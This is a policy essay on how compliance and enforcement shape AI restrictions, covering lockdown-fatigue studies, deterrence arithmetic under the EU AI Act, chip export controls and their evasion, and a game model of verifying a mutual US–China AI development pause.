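A strict law can restrict much less in practice than on paper if many people don't obey it. When Italy's regulator acted against ChatGPT in 2023, for example, many users got around the block within days. Choosing between a strict rule and a mild one therefore requires considering how many people or companies will follow each, for how long, and what will happen to those who don't.

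### Strict rules that people ignore

*Impact of adherence and stringency on the effectiveness of lockdown measures* (Brunekreef, Teslya and colleagues, 2025) simulates an epidemic in which loosening a strict rule because people won't follow it often fails. In the model, a lockdown starts when the share of people infected passes a trigger, and ends when it falls below 0.15%. Its stringency is the share of contacts it tries to cut. Half the population starts out careful, and the other half starts out careless, taking no precautions. Careful people follow the lockdown, but two careless people may go on meeting. To represent fatigue, the model makes more people careless the longer and stricter the lockdown is.

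Suppose the government orders a lockdown that bans all contact, and careless people ignore it. If half the population is careless and people mix at random, a quarter of contacts are between two careless people, so the lockdown still cuts 75% of contacts. Once fatigue has made 90% of people careless, the lockdown cuts only 19%.

In the simulations, lockdowns that cut at least 75% of contacts were short and kept the outbreak small if everyone obeyed them. When careless people ignored the rules completely, a lockdown lasted about 30 weeks or more. The outbreak could then be 20% larger than with no lockdown, because tired people also gave up precautions such as washing their hands.

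Mild lockdowns did badly too. Cutting contacts by a quarter failed even when everyone complied, because infections never fell far enough for the lockdown to end. People spent most of the year in lockdown and grew tired of it. Cutting contacts by half helped only when everyone complied.

Brunekreef and colleagues did not fit their theoretical model to data from a real epidemic. Mild lockdowns also failed in the model partly because of its exit rule, and would have caused less fatigue with a fixed end date. By contrast, Spiliopoulos's study of 132 countries found that moderate rules achieved most of the benefit. Still, the model shows that poor compliance is not automatically a reason for a milder rule. If a restriction has to reach some minimum effect before it can end, a mild one may last much longer and still fail.

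### How long people keep complying

Whether people tired of COVID-19 restrictions was controversial in 2020. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) examined this using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries. It adjusted for how strict the rules were at each point, so the results show how behaviour changed under rules of similar strength.

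| Behaviour, on a five-point scale | Change after 5–6 months | Change after 7–8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

Mobile-phone data from 124 countries showed the same pattern for staying at home. Compliance with the most burdensome rules fell for about half a year and then partly recovered, while mask-wearing, which takes little effort and becomes a habit, kept rising. The decline was smaller in countries where people trusted one another more. Petherick and colleagues caution that their data cannot show why behaviour changed. Fatigue is one explanation, but people may also have decided that the virus was less dangerous than they had feared.

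Michie and West argued in *The concept of “fatigue” in tackling covid-19* (2020) that Britain had not yet seen a decline in compliance that could count as fatigue. They thought some people lacked the means or opportunity to follow the rules, which is a reason to help them rather than relax the rules. Later evidence supports some role for fatigue. *Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* describes an experiment with 1,584 people in which making participants feel more demotivated reduced their intention to follow health advice.

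People may care more about how long a restriction lasts than how much it covers. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which people became less willing to accept a lockdown mainly as it got longer, while the extent of the rules made little difference. This favours short, strict restrictions over long, mild ones, although accepting a hypothetical lockdown is easier than living through a real one.

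People may also change their behaviour without any order. Goolsbee and Syverson (2020), in *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, used phone-location data to count visits to 2.25 million American businesses. They compared businesses in the same local area but on opposite sides of a state or county border, where only one side had a stay-at-home order. Visits fell by about 60% overall, but the orders explained only 7 percentage points of this. Most customers stayed away by choice, especially from the busiest shops and in places where more people had died of COVID-19. When governments lifted the orders, visits rose by only about 5%.

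Syverson warned that this does not make lockdowns useless, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where he and Goolsbee teach. People take precautions to protect themselves and may give too little weight to the danger they pose to others. AI companies have less reason than shoppers to hold back voluntarily, so an AI regulator would have to rely more on enforcement.

### What it takes to deter a company

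The usual economic account of enforcement goes back to Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay he first published in 1968. It treats a potential offender as someone who weighs costs and benefits. A company that cares only about money obeys a rule if

$$G<pF,$$

where $G$ is its gain from breaking the rule, $p$ is the chance that the regulator detects and punishes the violation, and $F$ is the penalty.

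Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected fine is $0.75 billion. Suppose that secretly training a forbidden model would give the company a few months' lead over its rivals, worth $2.5 billion in profit.

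| Chance of detection | Expected fine at the EU maximum | Fine needed to deter the violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $0.15 billion | $25 billion, or 50% of turnover |
| 50% | $0.75 billion | $5 billion, or 10% of turnover |
| 100% | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion, or 5% of turnover |

The EU's maximum fine is 3% of annual turnover, or about 11 days' worth. It would not deter this company even if detection were certain, because a lead in AI could easily be worth more. The $2.5 billion is invented, but the same reasoning applies to any gain larger than the fine.

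Large penalties can only partly replace inspectors. Becker's formula suggests that a government can save money on inspection by raising the penalty, but a company cannot pay more than it owns, and courts may hesitate to bankrupt a large employer over a violation that has not yet hurt anyone. A fine also cannot be enforced if the violation causes a catastrophe that leaves no one to collect it.

Taking away the gain deters violations better than a fine alone. Suppose the regulator makes the company delete the forbidden model before profiting from it, and also pay the $1.5 billion fine. The company then gains $2.5 billion only if it escapes detection, so it should obey once the chance of detection is above 62.5% ($2.5/(2.5+1.5)$). The Commission's power to order a model off the European market has a similar effect, but only on profits earned in Europe.

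For the most dangerous models, even this may come too late, because someone could steal or misuse the model before the regulator finds it. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want to prevent violations, for instance with chips that stop working without a valid licence. They argue that clear rules, enforcement and verification depend on one another. Companies ignore rules that aren't enforced and evade enforcement if nobody verifies compliance, and auditors can't identify a violation if the rule is unclear.

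### Auditors and whistleblowers

Raising the chance of detection requires people who can see what a company is doing. The AI Futures Project thinks interviews with staff and legal protection for whistleblowers might be enough to enforce a compute floor inside the United States if penalties were harsh. It would prefer to add auditors inside the company with a privileged employee's access. They could check, for example, that compute the company reports as serving customers isn't producing training data for its next model.

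Amodei has proposed a similar arrangement. According to The Indian Express, the outside evaluators would have desks, badges and company laptops, and mostly the same permissions as the company's own risk teams. They would examine both the training process and the finished models, and would report incidents. A company that grants this access voluntarily can also narrow it, and Mowshowitz says the labs have done so.

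Whistleblowers are most useful when many people have to know about a violation. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 64%, just enough to deter the company in the example above if being caught also meant losing the model. With ten people, the chance is 18%. Real employees influence one another, so the chances aren't independent, but a secret project is still easier to hide when it needs fewer people. AI that automates research would therefore make whistleblowers less effective, and regulators would have to rely more on auditors and technical monitoring.

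AI could also help auditors. The AI Futures Project suggests that an AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the company had broken the rule, and then have its memory erased. A company might accept this more readily than a human inspector who could later work for a competitor. The regulator would still need to trust that nobody had tampered with the system.

Outsiders can check the auditors more easily under some rules than others. A company could bribe officials to ignore a breach of a compute floor, but investigators could find evidence of the breach in compute records. A biased judgement of risk leaves no such evidence, so the AI Futures Project considers compute rules harder to corrupt than risk ceilings.

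### Chip export controls

The longest-running test of a restriction on AI compute is the US ban on selling advanced chips to China. The first version, from October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which matched the processing speed of its best chips for AI work but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, below the limit of 600. The Chinese company DeepSeek later reported that it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

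In October 2023 the US government dropped the data-exchange limit and added one on processing speed relative to the size of the chip, which brought the A800 and H800 under the ban. Nvidia then designed the H20. It had about 15% of the H100's processing speed but could move data in and out of memory faster, which matters a great deal for running models (inference). China could therefore still buy a chip that was poor for training but good for inference, just as inference was becoming more important.

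The government closed this gap in April 2025 by requiring a licence for the H20, and Nvidia expected to lose up to $5.5 billion on unsold stock and commitments. By August the government had agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. In December President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The H200 is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and its processing speed is more than three times the limit set in 2022. A rule of January 2026 allowed officials to approve such sales case by case and limited shipments to half the volume sold in the United States.

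Nobody knows how many banned chips have reached China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips entered China in the three months after the H20 rule. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips, so 140,000 smuggled chips would matter even though they went to many buyers.

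The controls have probably slowed Chinese developers despite these leaks. But they can't explain all of the sixteenfold gap in compute that IFP estimates, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend on chips. The Indian Express reports that in September 2026 Amodei still wanted stronger action against smuggling and against Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad.

Chip controls have weakened in three ways that could also affect other compute limits. Nvidia designed products around the exact wording of the rules, smugglers supplied some of the banned chips, and the government later allowed sales it had forbidden. More inspectors would help only with smuggling. Stopping companies from designing around the rules requires a regulator that can change its limits quickly, and a change of government policy can undo even a well-enforced restriction.

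### How much time a lead gives

Whether a country can restrict its own companies without losing its lead depends on its rival's catch-up time, which is how long the rival would need to draw level if the leader stopped completely. This can be longer than the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up, although it is only four to eight months behind.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains the difference. A rival that is behind advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means learning from the leader's models and methods. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to learn. If the rival's own research moves at speed $a$ and diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the gap each month, it catches up with a halted leader from an initial gap $G_0$ in

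$$T=\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1+\frac{\delta G_0}{a}\right)$$

months.

Suppose the rival is six months behind when the leader stops, and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion at that point. When it has closed half the gap, its speed has fallen to 60% of its initial level. By the time it catches up, its speed has fallen to 20%, the speed of its own research. Catching up takes about 12 months, compared with six if all of its progress came from its own research at a constant speed.

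These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the share of progress that comes from diffusion. Gan inferred it from the AI Futures Project's guesses of the lead and the catch-up time. With the same catch-up time, a four-month lead would imply a share of 94%, and an eight-month lead would imply 58%.

In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, which roughly represents chip controls, lengthens it only to 13.3. If diffusion is this important, protecting American models and methods might delay the rival more than tighter chip controls would. Gan doesn't compare the costs of the two approaches.

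### Why a mutual pause gets harder to keep

If both countries pause, neither loses ground, so the pause can last longer. In Gan's scenario, a race to AI that outperforms top human experts carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month mutual pause with continued safety research lowers this to 27%, and a 24-month one to 7%. These results apply if the danger from both countries ends when the first one builds such AI. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it does too, the chance of catastrophe with a 24-month pause is 79%.

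Either country might still advance in secret. The other country's response window is the time it has to discover the violation and restart its own programme before it loses its position. Gan sets the leader's response window equal to the time the rival would need to catch up.

In the scenario, the rival's catch-up time shrinks during the pause even if both countries obey and neither builds a better model. It falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two, because compute keeps doubling every six months. A country that decides to cheat after a year can therefore do research twice as fast as it could have at the start.

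To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each outcome an assumed value for each country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If inspectors catch the cheater in time, the other country restarts and both are back in the race. Cheating is not worthwhile if

$$2.5\ge p\times1.0+(1-p)\times3.2,$$

so inspectors need a 32% chance of finding the violation within the window. As with fines, they don't have to catch every cheater to deter cheating. At this level, though, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time, and a government that can't accept that risk would need far more monitoring.

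When the window is shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32% chance. Faster inspection costs more, and neither country will spend more on it than the 1.5 it gains from restraint.

| Months into the pause | Rival's catch-up time | Average time inspectors may take to find a violation | Cost of monitoring to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 27 months | 1.01 |
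| 12 | 8.6 months | 22 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 19 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 15 months | 1.80 |

The cost passes 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.9 months. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but at least one country would rather race than pay them. This date depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries gain from the agreement |
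|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| A country needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The rival has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never |

Gan assumes that matched safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%. This makes restraint more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay more for monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement holds until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a cheater to catch up before it ends.

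A rival with equal compute that relies on its own research would catch up in 4.4 months rather than 12. At the original monitoring cost, an agreement with such a rival could not begin, but halving the cost would make one possible. Countries therefore need cheap monitoring most when they are closely matched.

### How far to trust the clock

Gan chose the values and monitoring costs behind all of these dates for illustration, and says the dates are not estimates of how long a treaty would last. When he replaces the game's assumed risks with those from his own scenario, the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. At the start, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if it detected cheating, so its threat to restart isn't believable. Safety research gradually makes the threat believable, and later the shrinking window ends the agreement.

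The example also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a decisive advantage. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final goal first. This kind of cheating gains the follower nothing if only the final goal matters, but it could matter a great deal if a temporary lead lets a country steal secrets or disable its rival's data centres.

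Gan's game leaves out false alarms, and it covers only secret violations. The Soviet Union ended the nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 openly, and better monitoring would not have stopped it. The game also leaves out repeated dealings between the countries, which might make cooperation easier.

The more dependable finding is that a mutual pause becomes harder to enforce while compute keeps growing. By the same reasoning, an agreement that also slowed compute growth should last longer. This matters for the five-year pause in *AI 2040: Plan A*. *Plan A* also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to reduce the danger from overhang if the agreement collapsed.

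### When one country's limits raise global risk

A restriction can make a country's own AI safer but the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly risk ceiling lowers the chance that the leader's AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 65%, and a rule that makes researchers use older models lowers it to 68%. These figures ignore the rival, and the results are very different if the rival races at full speed.

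| Leader's policy while the rival races | Global chance of catastrophe if the first arrival ends the danger | If both countries' development runs to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Older models for research | 87% | 97% |
| Compute floors (5% capability research, 25% safety) | 41% | 86% |
| 12-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

The risk ceiling and the rule on older models slow the leader most when its models are already very capable. A rival then has time to reach the same dangerous level with worse safety practices, and both countries run dangerous systems at once. This late timing is the AI Futures Project's main argument for a ceiling at home, but it is a weakness when a rival is close behind.

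How much this finding matters depends on whether the leader's arrival ends the danger from the rival. Gan assumes it does in his main case, for example because the leader uses its AI to protect the world from the rival's. Without that assumption, the risk is about 99% with either the ceiling or no limit, and the rule on older models lowers it slightly. His ceiling also stays fixed while the rival advances, whereas the AI Futures Project would relax the limit if China sped up. A country acting alone should still check how a late slowdown would affect its lead. In Gan's example, the leader must use at least 0.85% of its compute for capability research to stay ahead, and at that level it has no time to respond to a surprise.

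### Milder, shorter or simpler?

Weak enforcement favours a milder rule when companies would evade a strict one and every bit of slowing helps. If a rule orders an 80% cut in research compute but companies accounting for only 40% of that compute obey, the total falls by 32%. If the rule orders a 50% cut and companies accounting for 90% obey, the total falls by 45%. Fines are also less likely to deter companies from breaking a stricter limit, because breaking it is usually more profitable. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, so with a 50% chance of detection, it can expect a company to obey a rule only if the company would gain less than 1.5% of its turnover by breaking it.

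Loosening a restriction to improve compliance is the wrong response if the restriction must reach a minimum level to work. A compute cap that still permits dangerous models is not useful even if everyone obeys it. The government needs better detection, larger penalties or both before it can rely on a cap strict enough to work.

When compliance declines over time, a shorter restriction makes more sense. The German lockdown experiment and Gan's shrinking response window both support this, for very different reasons. Two countries whose monitoring would stop being worthwhile after 19 months could agree on a 12-month pause and renew it only if inspections had become cheaper or faster. This works if researchers can do something useful in a year. If the safety problem takes a decade to solve, the pause would have to be renewed many times, and one failure could end it. Light duties such as keeping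 training records could stay in force between pauses, much as people kept wearing masks after they began meeting again.

A simpler rule, such as a compute floor instead of a risk ceiling, helps when the main difficulty is finding or proving violations. It will restrict some harmless work and miss some dangerous work, but companies will find it harder to dispute what it requires. Companies may still design around a simple number, as Nvidia did with the A800 and H20 chips, so the regulator needs the authority to revise the number quickly and enough access to notice when this starts happening.
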